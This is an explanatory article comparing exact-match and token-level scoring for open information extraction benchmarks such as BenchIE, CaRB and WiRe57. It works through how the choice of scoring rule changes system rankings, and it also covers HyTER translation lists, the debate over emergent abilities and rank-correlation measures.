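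The published scores don't show how much this matters. The scores that Gashteovski and colleagues report for ClausIE correspond to 345 facts found and 341 extractions that matched nothing. ClausIE may have produced many more than 345 correct triples for those facts, but the scores wouldn't reflect the extra ones.

Long extractions gain little under this system. (He; became; a founding justice of the High Court of Australia) contains all the words of facts 3, 4 and 5, but matches only the synset for fact 3. To get credit for the other two, an extractor has to return nearly the same words with the boundaries between slots in different places. This is why BenchIE is, as *DiffIE* puts it, "substantially harder to game by over-extraction" than token-level scoring. But an extractor that states everything once, in one correct triple, gets a recall of only 1/3 for this part of the sentence.

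### Are the lists complete?

If a correct wording is missing from the list, exact match rejects it just as it would with a single gold answer. Lamarche and Langlais tested BenchIE's lists on a random sample of 50 of the 300 sentences. They read the output of four extractors, looking for triples they considered valid that should have matched a listed fact but didn't. They found at least one such triple for 26 of the 50 sentences.

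The 52% figure may make the problem sound worse than it is, because it counts sentences, each with several facts and output from four extractors. The share of individual triples that BenchIE wrongly rejected could be much smaller. The choice of extractors probably mattered too. Only one of the four, OpenIE6, was among the systems whose output the BenchIE experts had used to fill gaps in their lists. The other three were ReVerb, IMoJIE and CompactIE (a neural extractor trained to write short triples). Still, a benchmark has to work for systems its designers haven't seen.

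Lamarche and Langlais also looked for errors in the synsets themselves. Several kinds were common, and each distorts the score in its own way:

| Problem | Sentences affected, out of 50 | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| The list lacks a fact | 26 | A correct extraction counts as an error |
| The list contains a false fact | 15 | A false extraction earns credit, and leaving it out lowers recall |
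| Two synsets share a wording | 28 | One extraction can count as two facts |
| One synset mixes different facts | 15 | Finding one of the facts earns as much as finding them all |

For instance, one BenchIE sentence lists the kinds of fraud an agency handles. A single synset covers money laundering, drug smuggling, tax credits, direct taxes and indirect taxes, so an extractor that finds only drug smuggling gets the same credit as one that finds all five. By contrast, Lamarche and Langlais cite facts 3 and 4 of the sentence about the prime minister as an example of double annotation, because both synsets include the statement that he became a justice of the High Court, with the relation ending in different places.

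Some of the facts were missing by design, so part of the 52% reflects a disagreement about what the task is. BenchIE covers only facts whose relation appears in the sentence, usually as a verb. From the phrase "Marc's own label, Frazzy Frog Music", a reader can infer that Frazzy Frog Music is Marc's label, but BenchIE leaves this fact out because the phrase has no verb. Lamarche and Langlais think a benchmark should include simple inferences like this one. In a sample of their own annotations, 34% of the facts involved some inference, compared with 2.5% in a BenchIE sample.

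False entries are more serious, because exact match cannot detect them. Friedrich and colleagues print the synsets for a sentence about Sen. Mitchell, who was confident he had enough votes to block a measure. "Sufficient votes" is correctly listed as an acceptable object, but another synset in the same table includes "confident he has sufficient actions", the kind of error they criticize CaRB for rewarding. This is probably a slip in the printed table. If the benchmark's own file had the same entry, though, an extractor that made this mistake would get full credit, whereas CaRB would at least have deducted some points for missing words.

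### BenchIE^FL: better lists and looser matching

Lamarche then re-annotated all 300 sentences for BenchIE^FL. The new version has 1,798 synsets, compared with 1,354 in BenchIE by the researchers' own count. It has more because Lamarche included inferences and split facts into smaller ones. But each synset has only three entries on average, half as many as in BenchIE, partly because BenchIE^FL treats relations more strictly. It rules out wordings such as (Tokyo's population; is; over 13 million), which BenchIE's guidelines would allow.

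A single annotator may miss facts, so two more experienced researchers checked a sample of 25 sentences from each benchmark without knowing which was which. They found fewer problems in the new annotations than in the old, but each found at least five sentences where the new list was missing facts. The version they saw left out facts that needed heavier inference, which may explain some of the gaps.

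The lists are also shorter because Lamarche and Langlais no longer required a perfect match. They concluded that listing every valid wording is very hard in practice, and added three rules for cases where exact matching fails.

The first rule deals with triples that combine two facts. Suppose the gold list has separate triples for Chilly Gonzales living in Paris and living in Cologne, but an extractor returns (Chilly Gonzales; lived in; Paris and Cologne). The scorer removes one of the cities and checks again for a match. It does the same when the relation is a form of "is", so "is a Canadian musician" can match either "is Canadian" or "is a musician". Lamarche and Langlais give credit for only one of the two facts because they want to encourage extractors to keep facts apart. For "I ate an apple and an orange", the rule would give the unsplit triple a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.50,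 whereas CaRB gives it perfect recall but imperfect precision.

Another rule accepts some extractions that put the boundary between relation and argument in a different place. Suppose the gold list includes (Alex; broadcasts Music on; a website), where *Music* is the name of a web series, and an extractor returns (Alex; broadcasts; Music on a website), which has the same words in the same order. The scorer accepts the extraction if its relation and one of its arguments also appear together in another synset, as they do here in (Alex; broadcasts; Music). This condition keeps the rule from undoing the strictness about relations. A triple with the relation "was thrown" won't match "was thrown out of" unless "was thrown" also appears in a listed fact with one of the triple's arguments.

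The last rule is ordinary normalization. The scorer ignores punctuation and capital letters.

To test these rules, Lamarche and Langlais took the output of seven extractors for the 50 sampled sentences and decided by hand which extractions should match which facts. They then measured how well each version of the scorer reproduced their decisions:

| Scorer | F1 against decisions made by hand |
|---|---|
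| Exact match | 0.83 |
| With splitting of combined facts | 0.87 |
| With shifted boundaries | 0.87 |
| With both | 0.96 |
| With both, ignoring punctuation and capitals | 0.97 |

The F1 in this table measures the scorer, not the extractors. Under the test's guidelines, identical triples always match, so exact match should have made no false matches. If so, an F1 of 0.83 means it missed about 29% of the pairs that should have matched (a recall of 0.71). With all three rules, recall would be at least 0.94. Splitting and shifted boundaries together help more than the sum of their separate gains, presumably because some extractions need both.

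These figures probably overstate how well the new rules work. Lamarche and Langlais designed the rules by looking at the same 50 sentences they tested them on, and they don't report results on other sentences. They also tried training a program to make the match decisions, but it did poorly on pairs it hadn't seen. The 29% also doesn't measure how much BenchIE misses with its own lists, because the test used BenchIE^FL's shorter lists, which rely on the extra rules to cover missing wordings.

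Exact matching has a simple formula, but its list of gold answers is hard to write. Someone has to decide whether "over" belongs to the relation, whether "first" is optional and whether an inference counts as a fact. A bad decision can lose a system the whole point under exact matching, but usually only a fraction of a point under token-level scoring. The advantage of exact matching is that people can correct the list entry by entry, as Lamarche and Langlais did, whereas a token-level scorer weighs every word equally, however good its gold answers are.

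### The cost for longer output

The list of correct answers grows very quickly with the length of the output, because each choice of words multiplies the number of possible wordings. Dreyer and Marcu (2012), in *HyTER*, tried to list every correct English translation of whole sentences. Their annotators built the translations from smaller pieces. For a Spanish phrase meaning "the Italian prime minister Silvio Berlusconi", an annotator might enter five terms for "prime minister", two forms of Berlusconi's name, two ways of saying that the office is Italian and three ways of putting the title and name together. These combine to make 5 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 60 translations of a six-word phrase.

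Dreyer and Marcu applied this method to 204 Arabic and Chinese sentences averaging 24 words. A single annotator typically produced millions of translations per sentence, and combining the annotators' work gave hundreds of billions. Each annotator needed 2 to 2.5 hours per sentence, and Dreyer and Marcu recommend two or three annotators, so each sentence takes 4 to 7.5 hours in total and 300 sentences would take 1,200 to 2,250 hours. BenchIE's two experts needed about 160 hours in total for 300 sentences, because they were listing short triples made of words already in the sentence.

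Even these enormous lists were incomplete. When Dreyer and Marcu compared them with independently produced translations, the nearest listed translation still differed by an average of 19% for Arabic and 34% for Chinese, or about five and eight words in a 24-word sentence. Roughly half of the differences were minor, such as an optional "the", "this" in place of "that" or an alternative spelling. Some listed translations were also faulty, because pieces that are fine separately don't always fit together. Dreyer and Marcu showed three English speakers the listed translations closest to real human and machine output. For about one in ten, none of the speakers called the translation fully grammatical.

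With gaps like these, exact matching would have rejected many good translations, so Dreyer and Marcu didn't use it. Their metric finds the listed translation closest to the system's output and counts the edits between them. This is partial credit again, but with billions of gold answers, a correct translation should at least be close to one of them. *Automated Paraphrase Lattice Creation for HyTER Machine Translation Evaluation* (2018) notes that the need to make these lists by hand had restricted the metric's use on new data, and experiments with building them automatically.

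A benchmark can use different scoring rules for short and long answers from the same document. *ExtractBench* (2026), which tests how well language models extract structured data from PDF files, requires an exact match for identifiers but uses another language model to judge whether free text has the same meaning as the gold answer. An identifier such as an invoice number has only one correct form, so a single accepted answer is enough.

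## When does a change of scoring rule reverse a ranking?

Exact match never gives an answer more credit than token-level scoring, so switching to it lowers scores or leaves them unchanged. The ranking changes only if a higher-ranked system loses enough more than a lower-ranked one to close the gap between them. That depends on how often each system is exactly right and how closely its other answers match the reference.

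### The arithmetic of a reversal

Start with question answering, where a system gives one answer to each question. Let *E* be the share of answers that are exactly right, and let *q* be the average partial credit on the rest. An exact answer earns 1 under either rule, so:

- exact-match score = *E*
- token-level score *T* = *E* + (1 − *E*) × *q*

The credit that a system loses under token-level scoring is (1 − *E*) × (1 − *q*), which is the share of inexact answers multiplied by the average loss on each. The exact-match leader falls behind on *T* if it loses more credit than its rival. Here is a case where that happens:

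| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly right (*E*) | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Average credit on the rest (*q*) | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Lost credit | 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.35 | 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18 |
| Token-level score (*T*) | 0.65 | 0.82 |

System A gets half its answers exactly right but is far off on the others. System B is rarely exact but usually close. A leads by 40 points under exact match, and B leads by 17 under token-level scoring.

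The closer two systems are on exact match, the smaller the difference in partial credit needed to reverse their ranking. System B has 1.8 times as many inexact answers as A, so it overtakes A only if A loses more than 1.8 times as much credit per inexact answer. In the table, A loses 3.5 times as much, so B overtakes it. If B's exact-match score were 0.48 instead of 0.10, a *q* of 0.33 would be enough to beat A, whose *q* is 0.30.

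We can't tell from the arithmetic which system is better, because B's near misses could be correct answers worded differently from the reference answer or wrong answers with similar wording.

Triples complicate this because systems can return different numbers of them. Suppose the scorer pairs outputs with gold triples one-to-one and gives the pairs a total credit of *S*. If a system returns *n* triples and there are *m* gold triples, precision is *S*/*n*, recall is *S*/*m*, and F1 is 2*S*/(*n* + *m*).

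Suppose a text has ten gold triples. A cautious extractor returns six triples, of which five match exactly and one earns half credit. A prolific extractor returns 14, of which six match exactly, four earn 0.75 credit each and four match nothing.

| | Cautious | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-match credit | 5 | 6 |
| Exact-match F1 | 10/16 = 0.63 | 12/24 = 0.50 |
| Credit with partial matches | 5.5 | 9 |
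| F1 with partial matches | 11/16 = 0.69 | 18/24 = 0.75 |

The prolific extractor gets more triples exactly right but has the lower exact-match F1, because its other eight triples reduce its precision. Partial credit for four of those eight puts it ahead. So with triples, the ranking depends on the number of outputs as well as on *E* and *q*. It also depends on how triples are aligned. A many-to-one rule like the one CaRB uses for recall has no counterpart when each question has one answer.

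### Why a stricter rule can leave the order alone

A stricter scoring rule can leave a ranking unchanged. Suppose every answer has *L* tokens and a system gets each token right with probability *p*, independently. On average, its share of correct tokens is *p* and its exact-match score is *p* to the power *L*, since all *L* tokens have to be right. Both averages rise with *p*, so they rank systems in the same order.

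| Tokens correct (*p*) | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Exact-match scores fall steeply as answers get longer, and the gaps between systems change. But a higher *p* always gives a higher exact-match score, so both rules rank the systems in the same order. This is true even if the answers differ in length, as long as each system's *p* stays constant.

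A reversal requires systems whose errors are distributed differently. Consider two systems that each write ten answers of ten tokens:

- One makes ten errors, one in each answer. It gets 90% of the tokens right and none of the answers.
- The other makes twelve errors, all in the same two answers. It gets 88% of the tokens right and 80% of the answers.

If errors are independent, a system that gets 90% of tokens right would get about 35% of ten-token answers exactly right. The exact-match score would be much lower if the errors were spread evenly across answers, and much higher if they were concentrated in a few. Real systems could plausibly differ in this way. An extractor that always puts prepositions in the wrong slot makes a small error in many triples, whereas one that misreads a few difficult sentences makes large errors in a few triples.

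An all-or-nothing rule can also cover several answers instead of several tokens. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 language models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, the average for these five fell to 86%.

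Small failure rates compound quickly under a rule that requires every answer to be correct. A model that gets each answer right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get four in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row right 61% of the time.

The stricter rule also spread the models out. The top five were within about 2 points of each other on a single try, but their consistency scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Some of this spread would occur even if the order stayed the same, since 0.96 and 0.98 to the fourth power are 0.85 and 0.92. But the errors were also unevenly distributed, with visual perception accounting for 73% of wrong answers. Two models with the same single-try score could therefore differ in consistency, depending on whether their failures fall in a few families or are scattered across many.

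### The dispute over sudden jumps

The *p*-to-the-*L* formula was central to a dispute about whether language models acquire some abilities suddenly as they grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) collected tasks on which small models do no better than chance and models above a certain size do much better. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites results on adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

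Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that all-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look like a jump of this kind. Suppose each sum has four digits, each digit is one token, and errors are independent. Then exact-match scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to getting 32%, 53% and 95% of digits right. The last step in size is also much larger than the one before, so the gain in correct digits per doubling in size would have fallen from about 19 percentage points between the first two models to about 11 between the last two.

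To test the idea, Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers to two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems from four models in the GPT-3 family, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and scored the same answers in two ways. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits rose sharply at the largest size. Under token edit distance, which counts the tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, it improved more smoothly. If errors are independent, an answer of *L* tokens, each correct with probability *p*, needs roughly *L* × (1 − *p*) edits on average, which falls linearly as *p* rises.

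"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also attributes apparent jumps in ability to small test sets. A model that gets one sum in a thousand right will usually score zero on a test of 100 sums, so its later progress will look sudden. When the researchers added more test questions, even the small models scored above chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found evidence in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, where over 92% of the jumps that researchers had identified appeared under exact match or a similar all-or-nothing score for multiple-choice questions. But they acknowledged that token errors aren't independent and said that some jumps might still be real.

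Their argument is about the shape of a curve and doesn't involve a rank reversal. If *p* rises with size, the larger model leads under both rules, and the choice of rule affects only how large its lead appears.

Later evidence is mixed, and some of the objections concern the replacement metric. Berti and colleagues point out that a model that answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724 is only one token off, although the answer is wrong by 7,000. This is another case of false credit. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that token edit distance correlated poorly with exact match on a word-unscrambling task. Under the independence formula, the two should be closely correlated, so the formula seems to describe errors on that task badly.

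*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* had already reported three tasks where performance jumped under every available metric, including partial-credit metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count word sequences shared with a reference text. But Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that BLEU and ROUGE can also fall sharply when token errors become slightly more common, which weakens this evidence.

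A better test uses the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, which requires no string matching. Berti and colleagues report that Du and colleagues (2024) still found jumps on two exam benchmarks with measures of this kind. But they also describe an analysis by Sun and Wang (2025) of two sets, of 1,186 and 4,569 models, that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks.

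Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that fits parts of both positions. They trained many copies of the same model, varying only the random starting values and the order of the training data. At some sizes the copies split into two groups, one that had learned the task and one that hadn't. The share of copies that had learned it rose gradually with size. Researchers usually train only one copy at each size, so their results can jump when the copy at one size fails to learn the task and the copy at the next size learns it.

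Zhao and colleagues randomly reset the final layers of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, 80 times and trained each version further on a mixture of news and exam questions. With 10% exam questions, some versions scored near 0% on MMLU because they hadn't learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, while others scored 25%, the rate for random guessing, or higher. The split remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the models' probabilities instead of their accuracy, so all-or-nothing scoring didn't cause it. Because of this split, the ranking of two models can depend on which copy of each one researchers happen to train, even if the scoring rule stays the same.

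The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the sudden appearance of these abilities as contested. All-or-nothing scoring can exaggerate jumps in scores, but it doesn't explain all of them.

### How to measure a change in ranking

Researchers often summarize the agreement between two rankings with a rank correlation, which equals 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The two common versions are both simple to compute when no systems are tied.

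Kendall's correlation, written τ, compares the systems two at a time:

- τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Spearman's correlation, written ρ, uses *d*, the number of places that each system moves, and *n*, the number of systems:

- ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

Suppose one scorer ranks five systems in the order A, B, C, D, E. The table shows how each measure responds to different changes:

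| Order under the other scorer | Pairs reversed | Kendall's τ | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, D, E | 1 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| B, A, D, C, E | 2 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| B, C, D, E, A | 4 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

Spearman's correlation squares the number of places each system moves, so it falls especially far when one system drops from first place to last. Kendall's τ is easier to interpret because it translates directly into the share of pairs that are reversed. A τ of 0.80 means one pair in ten has changed order.

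Both measures ignore the sizes of the scores. A swap between A and B counts the same whether A had led by a tenth of a point or by 20 points. A lead of a tenth of a point might disappear with a different sample of test questions, so we can learn little about the scorers from its reversal. But if a 20-point lead turns into a 20-point deficit, the two scorers are rewarding different things, and someone choosing a system needs to know which of those things matters.

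Published leads are often small. DREEAM's published lead over ATLOP, another system that extracts relations from documents, was 0.33 F1 points. In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) retrained both and scored the systems' predictions against two versions of the gold answers. DREEAM led by 0.6 points with the original version, a statistical tie, and trailed by 2.2 points with the revised one.

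### An audit with the predictions held fixed

That comparison was part of a larger audit, in which Lu and colleagues kept systems' predictions fixed and rescored them under different rules that an evaluator could reasonably have chosen. They varied the scoring function, the version of the gold answers and the confidence threshold a system must meet before it outputs a relation. They also varied the output format and the prompt language, but those changes required running the models again.

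Lu and colleagues mainly tested systems on extracting relations from 498 documents in DocRED, a benchmark in which many relations can be found only by combining several sentences. They mostly compared systems on a gap instead of an overall score. The gap is a system's F1 on relations within a sentence minus its F1 on relations between sentences. Researchers cite a small gap as evidence that a system is good at combining sentences. A reversal here means that a different system has the larger gap, which doesn't necessarily change which system has the higher overall score.

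They made 57 checks on 21 pairs of systems and found 13 reversals:

| What changed | Reversals |
|---|---|
| Threshold | 10 |
| Version of the gold answers | 3 |
| Scoring function | 0 |

All ten threshold reversals come from comparing a fixed cut-off of 0.5 with each system's own method of choosing what to output. The fixed cut-off lowers the F1 of the ATLOP family by 47 to 61 points, because these systems learn their own threshold and their raw scores don't work as probabilities. Lu and colleagues also checked how published papers choose a threshold. Of the ten they could classify, seven used a learned or adaptive threshold, one used a fixed threshold, and two didn't report their method.

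The clearest reversal from changing the gold answers involved P3M and a version of ATLOP. With DocRED's original gold answers, ATLOP had a clear lead, with a gap 3.1 points larger than P3M's. With the revised answers, its gap was 0.5 points smaller, a difference too small to distinguish from zero, so the order reversed only nominally.

The revised answer list includes 10,887 relations that were missing from the original. If a system extracted one of them, it counted as an error under the original list but counts as correct under the revised one. The systems in the audit had found between 1,344 and 5,854 of these relations, so some gained far more than others from the revision. In the F1 formula for triples, *m* grows by the same amount for every system, but *S* grows only by the number of these relations that the system found.

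Lu and colleagues write that reversals concentrate among statistically tied pairs, where the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. Their DocRED results don't support this well. Their method for identifying ties flagged only 3 of the 13 reversals, and a looser version, which counts a pair as tied if it is tied under either scoring rule, flagged 5. The other eight pairs looked clearly separated under both rules, but in opposite directions. The extreme effect of the fixed cut-off probably explains much of this. The 13 reversals also aren't independent, because many involve the same systems. Lu and colleagues label this part of the audit exploratory, and they preregistered three other comparisons as their main tests.

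The evidence that reversals happen between nearly tied systems is stronger on TACRED, a benchmark for extracting relations from single sentences. When Lu and colleagues rescored 45 systems against corrected gold answers, 88 of the 990 pairs of systems changed order. Their method flagged all 88 pairs as ties, and in 40 of them the two systems were within half a point of each other.

They also prove that two systems can't switch places if the lead under the old rule is larger than the sum of the two systems' score changes, counting rises and falls alike as positive amounts. The lead shrinks most when the leader's score falls and its rival's rises. With a lead of 5 points and changes of 2 and 1.5, the leader would still be ahead by at least 1.5 points. In the example of systems A and B, the lead was 40 points but the scores changed by 15 and 72, so this condition didn't rule out a reversal.

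Large changes in scores don't guarantee a reversal, because the scores can move in the same direction. When Lu and colleagues changed the rule for deciding which relations count as being within a sentence, the gap shrank for all eight systems they tested, and no pair changed order. Finding out how far scores move usually requires rescoring the outputs, which also shows whether the ranking has changed.

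The audit also covered other tasks. For translation, it compared BLEU with chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters, and with BERTScore, which uses a neural network to compare the meanings of words. The values of τ for the results that involve a full set of pairs are:

| Task and change | Systems | Pairs reversed | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED, corrected gold answers | 45 | 88 of 990 | 0.82 |
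| Translation, BLEU to chrF | 16 | 3 of 120 | 0.95 |
| Translation, BLEU to BERTScore | 16 | 10 of 120 | 0.83 |
| SQuAD 2.0, exact match to F1 | 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |

Only the SQuAD 2.0 result in the table compares exact match with token-level scoring. Its τ is low mainly because it covers only three pairs of systems, so a single reversal lowers τ from 1 to 0.33. The two systems that switched places had also been flagged as tied by Lu and colleagues' method. A stronger test of the two rules needs more systems and larger gaps between them, which open information extraction provides.

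## How did open information extraction rankings change with the scorer?

Researchers have run many of the same open information extraction systems through several scorers. In four sets of published results, changing the scorer always changed the order of at least two systems:

| Comparison | Systems | Gold triples | Pairs that swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiRe57, token-level F1 and exact match | 7 | same | 5 of 21 |
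| OIE2016 and CaRB | 5 | different | 1 reported |
| CaRB's gold triples under four scorers | 12 | same | 11 to 21 of 65 |
| CaRB and BenchIE | 6 | different | 5 of 12 |

The last column excludes pairs that tied under either scorer. Only the two comparisons with the same gold triples isolate the effect of the scorer, and of those two only WiRe57 includes exact match. The twelve-system comparison uses only scorers that accept partial matches.

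### WiRe57: the same triples under exact match

Léchelle and colleagues ran seven extractors on their 57 sentences. They published each system's token-level F1, the number of triples it returned and the number that were identical to a gold triple. The last column below is an exact-match F1 calculated from these counts, not a score from the paper. It equals twice the number of exact matches divided by the sum of the system's triples and the 343 gold triples.

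| System | Triples returned | Exact matches | Token-level F1 | Exact-match F1 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinIE | 252 | 10 | 0.358 | 0.034 |
| ClausIE | 223 | 24 | 0.342 | 0.085 |
| OpenIE 4 | 101 | 5 | 0.267 | 0.023 |
| Ollie | 145 | 8 | 0.239 | 0.033 |
| ReVerb | 79 | 13 | 0.200 | 0.062 |
| Stanford Open IE | 371 | 2 | 0.198 | 0.006 |
| PropS | 184 | 0 | 0.187 | 0.000 |

Under exact match, MinIE drops from first to third, ClausIE moves to first, and ReVerb rises from fifth to second. Five of the 21 pairs of systems swap order, which gives a Kendall's τ of 0.52.

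ReVerb returned only 79 triples, but one in six was an exact match, compared with one in 25 for MinIE. Under token-level scoring, ReVerb's main weakness is its recall of 0.12, far below MinIE's 0.32. Under exact match, every system's recall is very low, so finding few facts puts ReVerb at much less of a disadvantage.

The swap between MinIE and ClausIE is more informative because MinIE edits ClausIE's triples. It moves words from the object to the relation and cuts words it treats as unnecessary. For the sentence about John Crozier Jr., ClausIE returned (His son; was; an early aviation pioneer) and MinIE returned (son; was; early aviation pioneer). If ClausIE's version were the gold triple, MinIE's would get a token-level F1 of 0.83 but zero under exact match. Such edits probably explain much of why MinIE scored slightly higher than ClausIE under token-level scoring but had fewer than half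 as many exact matches.

The exact-match scores are all lower than they would be under an ordinary exact-match rule, because a match had to include words that the annotators had inferred. In 186 of the 343 gold triples, the annotators had added or reworded something to make the fact explicit, as in (2017 global growth; was; 3.4 percent), where "was" is not in the sentence. The token-level scorer ignores these inferred words. If all the exact matches came from the other 157 gold triples, and only those counted, ClausIE and ReVerb would still lead, with F1 scores of 0.126 and 0.110, but Ollie would pass MinIE, 0.053 to 0.049. MinIE's third place might therefore depend on the inferred words, though the order of the top two doesn't.

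### OIE2016 and CaRB: PropS and ClausIE swap places

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested five extractors on CaRB and found that one pair ranked in a different order than on OIE2016. PropS had been ahead of ClausIE at every confidence cut-off on OIE2016, but it came last on CaRB, with an F1 of 0.32 to ClausIE's 0.45. CaRB had both new gold triples and a new scorer, so the result doesn't show which change caused the swap.

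Bhardwaj and colleagues asked people which system was better. They picked 100 test sentences at random and showed four crowd workers both systems' triples for each sentence, in random order. The workers could choose either system or call them equal, and the majority decided the result:

- ClausIE was better for 69 sentences.
- PropS was better for 15.
- The other 16 were ties.

That is strong evidence that ClausIE was the better of the two by the workers' standards. But the workers had all qualified to write CaRB's gold triples, so they had learned its guidelines and may have preferred triples in the same style. The check also covers only one pair of systems, so it can't confirm the rest of CaRB's ranking.

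Results from other benchmarks suggest that OIE2016's gold triples caused the swap more than its matching rule did. On WiRe57, whose gold triples came from experts, ClausIE beats PropS under both token-level scoring and exact match. When researchers later applied OIE2016's matching rule to CaRB's gold triples, ClausIE came second of twelve systems, so the rule doesn't seem to put ClausIE at a disadvantage. PropS wasn't among the twelve, which makes this evidence indirect. Stanovsky and Dagan, who built OIE2016, also helped develop PropS, so the benchmark and the extractor may share conventions about what a triple should look like.

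### Twelve extractors, one set of gold triples

The twelve-system test comes from the paper that introduced OpenIE6. Kolluru and colleagues scored every system against CaRB's gold triples for 641 sentences, using four scorers:

- CaRB's own scorer, which uses many-to-one alignment for recall
- a version of CaRB's scorer that uses one-to-one alignment throughout
- OIE2016's scorer, which gives a full point for any sufficient overlap
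- WiRe57's scorer, which counts words slot by slot with one-to-one alignment

The table shows F1 out of 100, with each system's rank in brackets. "OpenIE6, no splitting" is OpenIE6 without the component that splits conjunctions, and IGL-OIE is a simpler version of that reduced system.

| System | CaRB | CaRB, one-to-one | OIE2016 rule | WiRe57 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenIE6, no splitting | 54.0 (1) | 42.8 (2) | 59.2 (4) | 36.8 (2) |
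| IMoJIE | 53.5 (2) | 41.4 (4) | 56.8 (5) | 36.0 (3) |
| OpenIE6 | 52.7 (3) | 46.4 (1) | 65.6 (1) | 40.0 (1) |
| IGL-OIE | 52.4 (4) | 41.1 (5) | 55.0 (7) | 34.9 (5) |
| OpenIE 4 | 51.6 (5=) | 40.5 (6) | 54.3 (8) | 34.4 (6) |
| NeuralOIE | 51.6 (5=) | 38.7 (9) | 53.5 (10) | 33.3 (7) |
| RnnOIE | 49.0 (7) | 39.5 (8) | 56.0 (6) | 26.4 (11) |
| SpanOIE | 48.5 (8) | 37.9 (11) | 54.0 (9) | 31.9 (9) |
| OpenIE5 | 48.0 (9) | 42.7 (3) | 59.9 (3) | 35.4 (4) |
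| ClausIE | 45.0 (10) | 40.2 (7) | 61.0 (2) | 33.2 (8) |
| MinIE | 41.9 (11) | 38.4 (10) | 52.3 (11) | 28.5 (10) |
| SenseOIE | 28.2 (12) | 23.9 (12) | 31.1 (12) | 10.7 (12) |

Replacing CaRB's scorer with OIE2016's reverses the order of 21 of the 65 pairs of systems that aren't tied. ClausIE moves the most, from tenth to second. Some of its reversals are large enough that a different sample of sentences couldn't easily have undone them. For example, it trails NeuralOIE by 6.6 points under CaRB's scorer and leads it by 7.5 under OIE2016's.

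ClausIE often produces long triples and states the same fact more than once. It probably benefits from OIE2016's scorer, which doesn't penalize long triples and can reward repeated facts. MinIE also restates facts, but its triples are shorter and cover less of each gold triple, which may be why it stays in eleventh place.

The one-to-one version of CaRB's scorer changes only the alignment for recall, which reverses the order of 13 of the 65 pairs. WiRe57's scorer reverses 11.

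Scores on the same gold triples vary so much between scorers that a record means little unless the reader knows which scorer produced it. Vasilkovsky, Alekseev and colleagues (2022), in *DetIE*, reported a new best F1 of 67.7 on CaRB "evaluated as OIE2016". OpenIE6 scored 65.6 under the same rule, so the gain was 2.1 points. Compared with 54.0, the best score under CaRB's own scorer, the gain would appear to be almost 14 points. In their survey, Zhou and colleagues avoid this confusion by listing results on CaRB's gold triples in a separate column for each matching rule.

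### Why splitting conjunctions lowers the CaRB score

OpenIE6 has a component that finds words or phrases joined by "and" or "or". It splits the sentence into several simpler ones, runs the extractor on each and merges the results. Adding this component lowered F1 from 54.0 to 52.7 under CaRB's scorer but raised it under the other three scorers, by 3.6, 6.4 and 3.2 points. The pattern was the same on the validation sentences.

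Splitting is right for some sentences and wrong for others. "I ate an apple and an orange" contains two facts, and a system should return a triple for each. But "Talks resumed between USA and China" contains only one, because (Talks; resumed; between USA) makes no sense. Kolluru and colleagues use these sentences to compare a system that always splits with one that never does:

| Sentence | Output | CaRB F1 | One-to-one F1 |
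|---|---|---|---|
| Apple and orange | two triples (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Apple and orange | one triple (wrong) | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| USA and China | one triple (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| USA and China | two triples (wrong) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The unsplit apple triple has a precision of 0.57 under both scorers. Its recall is 1 under CaRB's scorer, which counts it toward both gold triples, but 0.50 under one-to-one alignment.

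When a system wrongly splits the sentence about the talks, only one of its two triples can be paired with the gold triple for precision, so precision is 0.50. Each triple contains four of the gold triple's six words, so recall is 0.67. Recall is the same under one-to-one and many-to-one alignment because there is only one gold triple.

CaRB's scorer therefore deducts more for a wrong split (0.43) than for a missed one (0.27). This could affect the ranking on a hypothetical test made up entirely of sentences like these two, with F1 averaged over the sentences. Under CaRB's scorer, a system that always splits would beat one that never does only if more than about 61% of the sentences were like the apple one. With one-to-one alignment, the threshold would be about 48%.

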